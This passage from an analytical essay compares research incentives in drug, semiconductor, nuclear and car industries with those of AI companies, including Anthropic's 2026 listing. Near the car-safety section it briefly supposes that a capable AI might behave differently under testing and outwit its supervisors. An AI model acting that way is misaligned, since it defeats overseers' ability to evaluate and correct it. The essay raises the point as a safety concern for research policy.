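There can be a market for the more practical work. A start-up that builds a tool for detecting bad behaviour in today's models can demonstrate and sell it to AI companies. A group working on agent foundations has nothing similar to offer. Investors did back Sutskever's company, but they presumably hope it will build a very valuable AI system. They can expect no such reward from theoretical work, so that work has to rely more on public money and on grants from funders who tolerate failure.

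The most serious difference is that researchers have no accepted way to tell whether an alignment method that works on current models will still work on much more capable ones. Drug companies have a similar problem with diseases for which animal tests are unreliable, but they can eventually try the drug on a few closely supervised volunteers. Even a small trial of an alignment method could be dangerous if the method fails on a system that can outwit its supervisors.

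Scannell also argues that drug companies invest too little in better tests, because once a new test has led to a treatment that works in people, rivals can copy the approach without having paid for the test. As of 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer drugs in human trials, having chosen them with laboratory and animal tests that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. If AI companies face the same incentives, they will produce plenty of new alignment methods but invest too little in ways to find out which ones will keep working.

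## Semiconductor research

Unlike drug companies, which look for a new molecule each time, chipmakers have spent more than half a century improving one device, the silicon transistor. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. According to Moore's law, which began as a forecast by Gordon Moore in 1965, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Silicon transistors became the industry's dominant design long ago, so if a settled design ends exploratory research, it should have done so in the chip industry.

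### Eighteen times the effort

Each doubling of chip density has taken more research than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

An earlier version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains how they measured this. Nobody has a list of everyone who worked on better chips, so they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with degrees, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. If firms spent $1 billion in a year when graduates earned $50,000, their effort would count as 20,000 researchers, even if half the money went on machines.

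"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by the number of researchers. Doubling every two years means growing by about 35% a year, and the paper treats this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over that period, so productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

The size of the fall depends on whose spending counts. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. Much of its later research may therefore have had little to do with density. Weighting each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents gives an eightfold fall, and a broader count gives a 26-fold one. For Intel alone the fall was 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

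Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asks why anyone should expect a fixed number of researchers to produce exponential growth. Each doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined. Chips became about three million times as dense between 1971 and 2014, and a given amount of research added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip at the end of the period as at the start. By that standard, researchers became far more productive. Bloom and colleagues accept that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

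Kressel argues in *The end of Moore's Law?* that fears of stagnation are premature, even though transistors are approaching their minimum size. Customers care more about computing power than transistor density.

Whichever yardstick we use, the 18-fold figure measures how much research firms did, not how exploratory it was. The extra researchers could all have been making small adjustments, so we need to look at what the money paid for.

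### What the consortia paid for

In the early 1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese rivals, who made memory chips more efficiently and with fewer defects. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) describes how American firms began to pay for research together. In 1982 their trade association set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which used members' money to fund university research. Few university researchers studied manufacturing, and the SRC called one of its programmes "Manufacturing Sciences" partly to make the subject more appealing to academics.

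Sematech, a larger consortium, followed in 1987. Fourteen manufacturers founded it, and the Defense Department agreed to pay half of its budget of about $200 million a year. But the members disagreed about what it should do. Small firms wanted help with their manufacturing processes, while larger ones wanted better equipment from their suppliers. Paolo Gargini, who worked at Intel and later chaired the industry's roadmap, recalls that no company wanted to give away its secrets. Gargini (2023) writes in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* that Sematech stalled until about 1990, when it turned to rescuing American equipment makers. The members all bought machines from these suppliers, so they could all benefit without showing each other their designs.

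Sematech spent much less on research further from manufacturing. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) reported that Sematech would fund about $10 million of work at universities and federal laboratories through the Semiconductor Research Corporation.

American equipment makers raised their market share from 45% in 1990 to 51% in 1992, and by 1993 American chipmakers had overtaken the Japanese. Khan gives Sematech only part of the credit, because a recession in Japan, changes in trade policy and the American firms' retreat from memory chips also helped.

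Sematech probably didn't fund much research that companies would otherwise have neglected. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describes a study by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who found that membership slightly reduced companies' spending on their own research relative to their sales, though the effect was only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow took this to mean that Sematech mainly saved its members from duplicating each other's work. If so, Sematech did little about Arrow's copying problem.

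### Roadmaps

For a long time, chipmakers knew roughly what the next chip would look like. If engineers make each side of a transistor 30% shorter, its area halves, so twice as many fit in the same space, and they switch faster. But no chipmaker could shrink transistors alone, because each new generation of chips needed new machines, chemicals and measuring tools from many suppliers at about the same time. A supplier that was three years early would have no customers, and one three years late would hold up everyone else.

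The industry responded with the roadmap, a joint forecast of what each future generation of chips would require. Firms had made such forecasts before, but in 1992 the American trade association took charge of them. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports that hundreds of people from companies, universities and government worked on them. The roadmap covered 15 years, or five generations.

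*Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how chipmakers and their suppliers listed the technologies that a new generation of chips would need and agreed when each should be ready. They then put more research into the likely "showstoppers", the missing technologies that could delay everything else. Sematech wanted a new generation every two years instead of every three, and the next one arrived a year early. Flamm accepts that growing competition also quickened the pace. Agreements between competitors on when to introduce new technology would normally attract antitrust scrutiny, but an American law from the 1980s gave research consortia limited protection.

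The roadmap influenced academic research too. Khan found that the SRC reorganised its programme to match the chapters of the 1994 edition, and that problems from the roadmap became a common theme in the competition for research grants. This drew academics towards the industry's most pressing short-term problems. The 1994 edition did encourage research into "novel devices", but in a section called "Needs Not Addressed", and the 1997 edition barely mentioned them.

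In the late 1990s the SRC set up new university centres where professors' own interests were supposed to guide the research. For most of the next decade, these centres too worked mainly on conventional silicon transistors.

### A forty-year gamble on light

Lithography, the printing of circuits, was one of the hardest problems on the roadmap. Chipmakers shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths of light, and by the 1980s engineers knew that the wavelength of the ultraviolet light they used would eventually be too long.

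Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier lithography. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum, with almost flawless mirrors instead of lenses. Lasers make the light by vaporising 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second.

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) shows that few people believed in the technology at first. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented his first results in 1986, his audience did not seem to believe him. That same year, researchers at Bell Labs asked the American government for support. The reviewers were extremely negative and said that chips would never need features as small as a tenth of a micron, but chipmakers were making smaller ones within about 20 years.

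The money came from different places as the work went on:

| Period | Who paid | What they paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1992 | NTT, Bell Labs and American national laboratories, later joined by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and Intel | First images, mirrors and light sources |
| 1994 to the mid-1990s | The US Department of Energy | A joint programme at three national laboratories and Bell Labs |
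| 1997–2004 | EUV LLC, a consortium led by Intel; in Europe and Japan, governments and companies | Prototype machines |
| 2004–2011 | Sematech, the machine makers ASML, Nikon and Canon, and Intel | Masks, chemicals and test machines |
| 2012–2019 | ASML and its three biggest customers | A brighter light source and machines fit for factories |

The project nearly ended in the mid-1990s, when the Department of Energy cut its funding. Intel paid to keep the researchers together, then formed EUV LLC with the chipmakers AMD and Motorola. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, had pounded the table in anger when a colleague proposed the idea, but he went along because Moore saw no alternative. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that the consortium would pay $250 million over three years to cover all of the national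 laboratories' EUV costs.

Most experts would not have chosen EUV. In 1997 a Sematech task force ranked it fourth, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. Semiconductor Digest noted while the consortium was being planned that every option had major weaknesses. IBM and NTT had backed X-rays, and Nikon was backing electrons. EUV survived because different companies could back different methods, which Nelson thought was necessary for rapid progress. If the whole industry had followed the task force, EUV might well have been abandoned.

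EUV almost failed anyway. Engineers found ways to print finer patterns with the old ultraviolet light, which made EUV less urgent. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever make a profit from it. Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, leaving the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of EUV machines. ASML ran short of cash just as its customers were testing the first machines. In 2012 Intel committed $4 billion to buy ASML shares and fund further research, and the chipmakers Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. The first products with chips made using EUV went on sale in 2019.

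### Why no company did it alone

Intel came closest to paying for EUV by itself. It made enough money from personal computers to keep funding the research after the dot-com crash, when others could not. But it spent some of that money to bring in other companies. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV, and invested $20 million in Cymer, a small company developing the light source.

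Intel needed these companies because it did not make lithography machines. Even ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of an EUV machine and relies on some 5,000 suppliers for the rest. A chipmaker that paid for everything would also have struggled to keep the benefits to itself, since the suppliers would want to sell to its rivals. A machine maker, meanwhile, had to spend for years before it had anything to sell. In 2001 ASML and Nikon were taking orders at $15 million to $20 million a machine, but by 2010 the price was $120 million.

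The national laboratories did not need a customer to start. Some of the first American work came from scientists at Lawrence Livermore whose main job was laser fusion research. They could try an idea that chipmakers did not yet need, using skills the government had paid for with another purpose in mind.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is well known because it succeeded. X-ray lithography also had the backing of large companies and public money, but chipmakers never adopted it. DARPA spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography over 14 years, some of it on approaches other than EUV. Repeating EUV's success would likely mean paying for several failures as well.

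### When shrinking stopped being easy

Transistors were also running into limits. In 1971 Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, calculated that too much current would leak through an insulating layer inside the transistor once it thinned to about five nanometres. By 1991 Moore was asking what the industry planned to do about this, but according to Gargini nobody was willing to act. *1999 ITRS* (Burggraaf, 2000) described a "red-box" wall in the 1999 roadmap, beginning with the chips due after 2005.

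Chipmakers got past this obstacle by introducing new materials and a transistor of a different shape between 2003 and 2011. University researchers had proposed some of these changes long before anyone needed them. Sematech unexpectedly declined to build prototypes, so IMEC, a research centre in Belgium, built them instead.

These changes kept transistors shrinking, but computers stopped getting faster through higher clock speeds. The 2003 roadmap forecast that processors would run at 53 gigahertz by 2018, about 18 times as fast as they did then. Instead, clock speeds levelled off within a few years because the chips used too much power.

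Meanwhile, fewer companies wanted to pay for long-range research together. Khan reports that as factories became more expensive, the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 29 in 2001 to eight in 2015. The SRC lost members and began letting the remaining ones reserve their money for projects they chose, which turned part of the SRC into a private contractor. Sematech stopped being an independent organisation, and the American trade association sponsored its last roadmap in 2015.

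Companies had also closed many of the laboratories that might have taken over. In the 1980s Texas Instruments was developing switches based on quantum effects, in case silicon reached its limits. It shut its central laboratory in the 1990s, and the researchers moved to universities, where DARPA supported many of them.

Six American chipmakers set up the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, the main organised search for a new kind of switch, in 2005. Including public money, its budget was about $20 million a year, a tenth of Sematech's in its early years. Successive roadmaps listed more than 20 possible replacements for the silicon transistor, but by 2017 nobody had found one that worked well enough.

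These alternatives to silicon may not have deserved more support. People had been predicting the end of silicon since the 1960s, and chipmakers who ignored those predictions had done very well. In 2003, SRC researchers concluded that even completely different electronic switches might not do much better than the best silicon ones, because they would produce too much heat.

However, the comparisons favoured silicon. Researchers compared new devices with silicon on tasks that silicon already did well, and many of the devices had no working prototype. The industry also wanted any replacement to be compatible with existing chips. A slower device that kept its data when the power was off, for example, might score badly even if it made a new kind of computer possible. March warned that people skilled at a familiar method can overlook a better one.

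Some research moved from improving the transistor to designing whole chips. Google designed its own chips for AI, and other companies turned to graphics processors for machine learning. Gargini reports that such processors have put computing performance back on its historical trend. But Khan worries that specialised chips help only the companies that have a use for them, while a better transistor would help everyone.

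### Public programmes since then

DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative is the closest thing to a public search for alternatives. According to R&D World, the programme covers new materials, unusual computer architectures and new ways to design circuits.

Governments have put much larger sums into the industry as a whole. Khan, Ahn and colleagues report in *Understanding the Global Semiconductor R&D Landscape* that the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan have set aside billions of dollars for manufacturing and research, largely because of geopolitical rivalry and worries about supply. The American plans included a National Semiconductor Technology Center, which CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* compares with Sematech. The center was intended to work between basic research and the factory, where it could help with the kind of prototypes that Sematech had refused to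 build. These totals are weak evidence of support for rival designs, because a country can bring chip factories home without looking for a new kind of switch.

### Radical research for an incremental aim

For 50 years, chipmakers pursued much the same goal of doubling the number of transistors on each new chip. To do this, they had to learn to print circuits with light that cannot pass through air. Companies that only want to improve an existing product may therefore still need exploratory research. An AI company might likewise have to fund research to understand neural networks much better, just to make its next model reliable enough to sell.

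But chipmakers chose which risky projects to fund based on their roadmap. The $6 billion that ASML's customers committed in 2012 would have funded the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative for 300 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the customers received shares in ASML and building machines costs more than early research. Still, EUV was expected to extend a design they all used, while a new switch could have made much of their equipment and expertise obsolete.

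Some alignment research is in the same position as research on the new switches. Work on brain-like AGI safety, for instance, would matter most if future AI learned differently from today's models. A company could spend heavily on risky research to improve today's models and still see no reason to fund this safety work.

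## Safety research in nuclear power and cars

Customers can easily tell whether a computer chip has become faster, but they seldom notice an accident that did not happen. A company whose product design has settled might therefore neglect safety research unless courts and regulators push it to do more. Nuclear power and cars are useful cases to study because both industries settled on a design before the public became alarmed about the dangers.

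### How water-cooled reactors won

A nuclear reactor splits atoms to produce heat, which a coolant carries away. In a light-water reactor the coolant is ordinary water, which also slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the 1950s engineers were also trying gas, liquid metal and molten salt as coolants. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, writes that no reactor type was clearly the most promising in 1955, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began subsidising demonstration plants. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States.

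Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light water reactors over other designs largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early for submarines and spent heavily on developing them. Rofer (2015) explains in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* that when President Eisenhower wanted a civilian power station, the quickest way to get one was for the Navy's team to adapt a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant was running in less than four years.

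A head start like this can be hard to overcome. Suppose a water-cooled reactor costs $100 million because the manufacturer has built several. A gas-cooled one would cost $120 million now, but only $80 million once the manufacturer had built ten. An industry that plans to buy 100 reactors should switch, but no single electricity company wants to pay an extra $20 million to go first. Cowan notes that engineers consider light-water reactors inferior to other technologies, though this is hard to prove because the industry has less experience with the others.

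The manufacturers also subsidized plants. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But orders for nuclear plants rose from four in 1965 to 31 in 1967.

### Bigger reactors and less safety research

Many of the new plants were to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the industry had experience only with plants of 200 megawatts or less. Their size created a new safety problem. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and melts if nothing cools it. In a small plant, experts trusted the containment building, a strong outer shell, to hold the radioactive material in. By 1967 an AEC task force had accepted that the shell of a large plant might fail. The public's safety then depended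 on emergency pumps that would flood the reactor with water if a pipe broke.

The AEC had very little evidence that these systems would work. It had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but it diverted money from this and other safety research on water-cooled reactors to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. According to a history by Idaho National Laboratory, Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor research, and his colleagues thought industry could now take over work on water-cooled reactors, since electricity companies had ordered about 100 of them. Rofer suggests that the Navy's good safety record also made the problem look solved.

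In nuclear power, a settled design led to less safety research. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had caused the leak. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

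The news got out, and the AEC held public hearings that lasted 135 days. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, testified that he was astonished by how many people at government laboratories shared the group's doubts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* quotes his testimony.

### Alvin Weinberg and the molten-salt reactor

Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had helped start development of the pressurised light-water reactor, the kind the Navy used. Wadsworth (2008), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, writes that Weinberg's growing concern about reactor safety put him at odds with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In his memoirs, Weinberg recalled an influential congressman, Chet Holifield, telling him that if he was worried about safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. In 1972 the company that ran Oak Ridge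 for the AEC told him it was firing him. He took a year's leave and formally resigned in December 1973.

Oak Ridge had spent years on an unusual alternative, a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt. The salt hardly evaporates, so the reactor does not need the high pressure that a water-cooled one does. A small experimental version ran from 1965 to 1969, including more than 13,000 hours at full power, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Time Warp*.

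MacPherson, who led the molten salt programme in its early years, describes its end in *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (1985). In 1972 Oak Ridge asked for $350 million over 11 years to build a demonstration plant, but the AEC was already committed to the fast breeder programme, which would be spending about $400 million a year by 1975. The AEC rejected the proposal and in January 1973 ordered the laboratory to stop work on molten salt reactors. Work resumed a year later, for reasons MacPherson never understood, and the government closed the programme for good in 1976.

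MacPherson attributes the molten-salt reactor's cancellation to the fact that few people outside Oak Ridge understood the technology, while the breeder programme was spending money all over the country. The molten-salt reactor therefore lost to the breeder, another unproven design, and the AEC's decision to back only one alternative did more damage than light water did directly. The breeder failed too, as the government never finished the prototype it had planned in Tennessee.

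Nobody knows whether a full-sized molten-salt reactor would have been safer, because the programme ended before it built one. The experiment made the reactor's metal brittle, cracked its pipes and produced radioactive tritium that could escape through hot metal. MacPherson thought later research had solved these problems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) disputes a popular view among the reactor's supporters, that the experiment went so well that engineers need only build a bigger one.

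### Research after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle. About half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

Safety researchers had mostly been studying the sudden break of a large pipe, but the accident was a small leak that people made worse. Rofer argues that the research Shaw stopped might have prevented it, but this seems doubtful because that research was also mainly about large breaks.

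By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation from the AEC. Its research budget quadrupled, from $52 million in 1975 to $209 million in 1981. *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government, shows that much of the growth was not a response to the accident. It went to the Idaho test reactor, a project that began long before 1979. Idaho received about 40% of the money in both years, and the range of the NRC's safety research did not grow in proportion to its spending.

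Over the next five years, the budget fell to about $108 million, but the NRC doubled its research on estimating the risk of accidents and did more work on severe accidents. It paid for this by closing the Idaho test reactor and cutting other research. The accident therefore had a clearer effect on what the NRC studied than on how much it spent.

Most of this work still concerned the reactors that electricity companies already owned:

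| Sponsor | Annual nuclear research | For existing reactors | For safety |
|---|---:|---|---|
| NRC | $108 million | Almost all | Almost all |
| Electric Power Research Institute, funded by electricity companies | $65 million | 90–95% | About a third |
| Department of Energy | $182 million | Under 30%, mostly cleaning up old reactors | A small part |

(The institute's figures are for 1985 and the others for 1986. Manufacturers kept their own spending secret.)

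At least 70% of the Department of Energy's money, or about $127 million, went to advanced reactors. So exploration of new designs continued, but it had become separate from most safety research. The National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) criticized this separation. Designers of new reactors needed to know what safety standards they would have to meet, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was sponsoring almost no research that could help it set them.

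The NRC also neglected the most obvious lesson of Three Mile Island, the need to study human error. It introduced new rules on how plants should train operators and lay out control rooms, but by 1986 its research budget contained virtually nothing on the subject, according to *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*. Electricity companies had little reason to fund this research themselves, because they thought the licensing process would make it hard to install new technology in existing plants.

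Budget cuts made this narrowing worse. The National Academies committee observed that when money is short, research without an obvious and immediate benefit is the first to be cut. Between 1981 and 1986, the NRC's spending at universities fell by about two-thirds, to around $3 million, and much of what remained paid for running earthquake monitoring stations.

### Crash research before carmakers wanted it

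American carmakers had settled on the basic design of the car decades before they took much interest in how it injured people. In the early 1950s, safety campaigns mostly blamed drivers and roads. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, thought better design could save people even when a crash was unavoidable. His group at Cornell University collected reports from police and doctors to find out which parts of a car caused which injuries. They found that people thrown from a car were much more likely to die than those who stayed inside, so a stronger door latch could save lives.

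John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds to measure how much sudden braking a person could survive. He took up car safety partly because the Air Force was losing more men in road accidents than in plane crashes. The armed forces and the Public Health Service paid for much of this early research, although Ford and Chrysler later contributed to the work at Cornell. As with the first American work on extreme ultraviolet light, the researchers could start because someone had already paid to develop their skills for another purpose.

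In 1956 Ford fitted stronger latches and a safer steering wheel, and offered seat belts and padded dashboards as extras. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry decided that safety did not sell. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry's safety record. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. A few months later, Congress passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for every new car.

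The courts also changed their minds about liability. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors had no duty to design its cars for collisions. Two years later another appeals court ruled that it did, since any manufacturer can foresee that some of its cars will crash. (Lawsuits probably put less pressure on nuclear companies, because Congress had capped their liability for an accident in 1957.)

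### Thirty years to the airbag

John Hetrick, an American engineer, patented an airbag for cars in 1953, but carmakers were not interested. Airbags were also hard to build, since they have to detect a crash and inflate within a few hundredths of a second. Suppliers and some carmakers made progress on this in the 1960s, and in 1969 the US government proposed to require airbags.

Carmakers fought the requirement for most of the next two decades. They said that airbags were expensive, unreliable and unnecessary for anyone who wore a seat belt. Chrysler and others sued, and in 1972 they won a delay because the 1966 law required standards to be objective, and the government had not described its crash-test dummy precisely enough for every laboratory to get the same result. The judges did agree that the government could demand technology that companies had not yet perfected.

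General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped. Successive governments postponed, revived and, in 1981, cancelled a rule on airbags. In 1983 the Supreme Court found the cancellation unjustified and said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. Congress later required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

The government estimates that airbags had saved more than 50,000 American lives by 2017. They are a good example of regulation forcing companies to develop something new. The government had asked for protection that worked even if the driver did nothing, and engineers could not provide that by refining the seat belts of the time.

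### Designing for the test

Once the government has a standard test, engineers have a strong reason to concentrate on it. To pass the early airbag test, a car had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a wall. An airbag that can stop a man in that crash has to inflate very fast, and it can kill a child or a short driver who is too close. The government counted about 290 such deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Researchers had warned of this danger in the 1970s, but the government did not require tests with dummies of children and small women until 2000.

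The insurers' research institute found a similar problem with a test it introduced in 2012, in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers quickly strengthened their cars to do well in it. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating on that side. Some manufacturers had improved the driver's side, which the institute measured, and done less for the passenger's side. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too, and carmakers improved it.

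This research is narrow, but it works. US road deaths per mile driven fell by about 80% between 1966 and 2014. Many small improvements to the same basic kind of car contributed to the fall, as did better roads, more use of seat belts and less drunk driving. The tests did the most harm when they left out something important, such as the safety of children near an airbag.

### When safety research took a new direction

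The Atomic Energy Commission produced one of the most original ideas in nuclear safety while facing strong criticism. In 1972 it asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the probability of a major accident. A reactor has thousands of safety components. Rasmussen's team mapped the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated how likely each was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes this approach as novel.

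Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, such as a fire in cables they share, both fail about one time in 1,000. Adding a third pump on the same cables would hardly help. In 1975, a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment in this way.

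Critics found serious faults in Rasmussen's report, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. But regulators took the report's method much more seriously after Three Mile Island, where small failures had combined into a disaster. The method was a new way of thinking about safety, although regulators applied it mainly to the reactor design already in use.

Engineers did look again at other reactors. In 1984 Oak Ridge National Laboratory began studying alternatives, covering water-cooled, liquid-metal-cooled and high-temperature designs. By the late 1980s manufacturers were offering designs that greatly reduced the chance of a severe accident, but American electricity companies had ordered no new plants since 1978, so there was nobody to buy one. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* therefore goes too far in arguing that dependence on light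 water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor. Pressurised-water reactors still dominate construction worldwide, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

A public failure can change a product much faster if the company is still selling it. In 1997 a Swedish magazine tested the new Mercedes A-Class by swerving it as if to avoid an elk, and the car rolled over. Within months Mercedes fitted every A-Class with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The system already existed, mostly on expensive cars. It took a different approach to safety from stronger bodies and airbags, preventing crashes instead of making them easier to survive. The American government later required it in all new cars.

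### Learning from wreckage

Nuclear power and cars are not typical industries. People study them because their safety was so controversial, and the same safety research might have gone more smoothly in an industry that attracted less attention. Maturity and regulation also do not guarantee that spending on safety will keep rising. Public pressure and the 1966 law clearly made carmakers do more about safety, but the NRC halved its research budget within a few years of America's worst nuclear accident.

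Safety researchers in both industries could also learn from failures. About 50,000 people died on American roads in 1966, which gave researchers a great deal of evidence, and engineers could repeat a crash with dummies as often as they liked. Nuclear accidents were much rarer, but researchers could still examine the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Seven years after the accident, the Department of Energy was still spending about $30 million a year on removing and analysing its core.

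AI companies can study the failures of their current models in much the same way, but they may not be able to correct a failure once a system can outwit its supervisors. Crash tests also work partly because a car behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A capable AI system may behave differently during tests, so a company could improve its results on every agreed test without making the system safer when it isn't being tested.

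## What has happened to research at AI companies

AI companies build on a shared basic design, as makers of cars and nuclear reactors do, and spend enormous sums on it. But new firms keep entering the industry, and the leading ones keep overtaking each other. Research at several of the largest companies seems to have moved closer to their main products. The evidence comes mostly from a few reorganisations and from people who left, and competition explains these cases better than the industry's age does.

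### Is AI a mature industry?

Most companies build their language models on the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The cost of competing has also risen steeply. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from the publication Transformer, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors less than a decade ago, so a university could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. By 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000 processors and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

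*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. That is nearly three times as much as two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

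Heavy spending on equipment is typical of a mature industry, but growth this fast is not. These four companies did about a quarter of their all-time spending on such assets in the first nine months of 2026. In January they planned to spend roughly $640 billion in 2026, and by October they had raised that figure by at least $80 billion. This growth looks more like the middle phase of Utterback's model, when he thought research was probably most valuable, so his theory gives AI companies little reason to cut research yet.

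The leading companies also change places every few months. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, then fell behind again when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. By August 2026 Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because the model still trailed its rivals in tests of tasks such as coding. The companies compete on capability as well as price.

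New competitors are also still entering, including established companies. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) interviews Ali Farhadi, who leads a Microsoft team building in-house frontier models so that the company can eventually be self-sufficient. In Klepper's theory, the largest firms' low costs should eventually stop this kind of entry, but that has not happened yet.

The money already spent on hardware could make it harder to switch to other methods. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) describes a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because suitable machines happen to exist. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, date from the 1950s and 1980s. They became practical only in the 2010s, when researchers had enough data and could use graphics processors, which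 engineers had developed for video games. A method that needs a different kind of machine would now have to compete with one for which companies are buying hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment a year.

The AI industry has a dominant design for the architecture of its language models but is otherwise still far from settled. If AI companies are narrowing their research, they are doing so unusually early.

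### Anthropic goes public

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed to sell shares to the public. It raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

A stock-market listing is poor evidence of a mature industry, because young companies list too, and Anthropic is only five years old. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, and calls this disappointing. At that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Anthropic also appears to depend on improving its technology in a way that light-bulb makers in the 1950s did not. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic warns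 that it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

*Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose. Cash flow in those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so the loss does not show that it lacked money for long-term research.

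Despite having so much cash, Anthropic may not have much financial slack. It has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, roughly six times its cash, and will have to pay for most of this from future sales or new funding. Its researchers could still have slack in computing power if managers leave some of it free for projects with no immediate purpose.

Anthropic's owners have tried to limit the influence of outside shareholders. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

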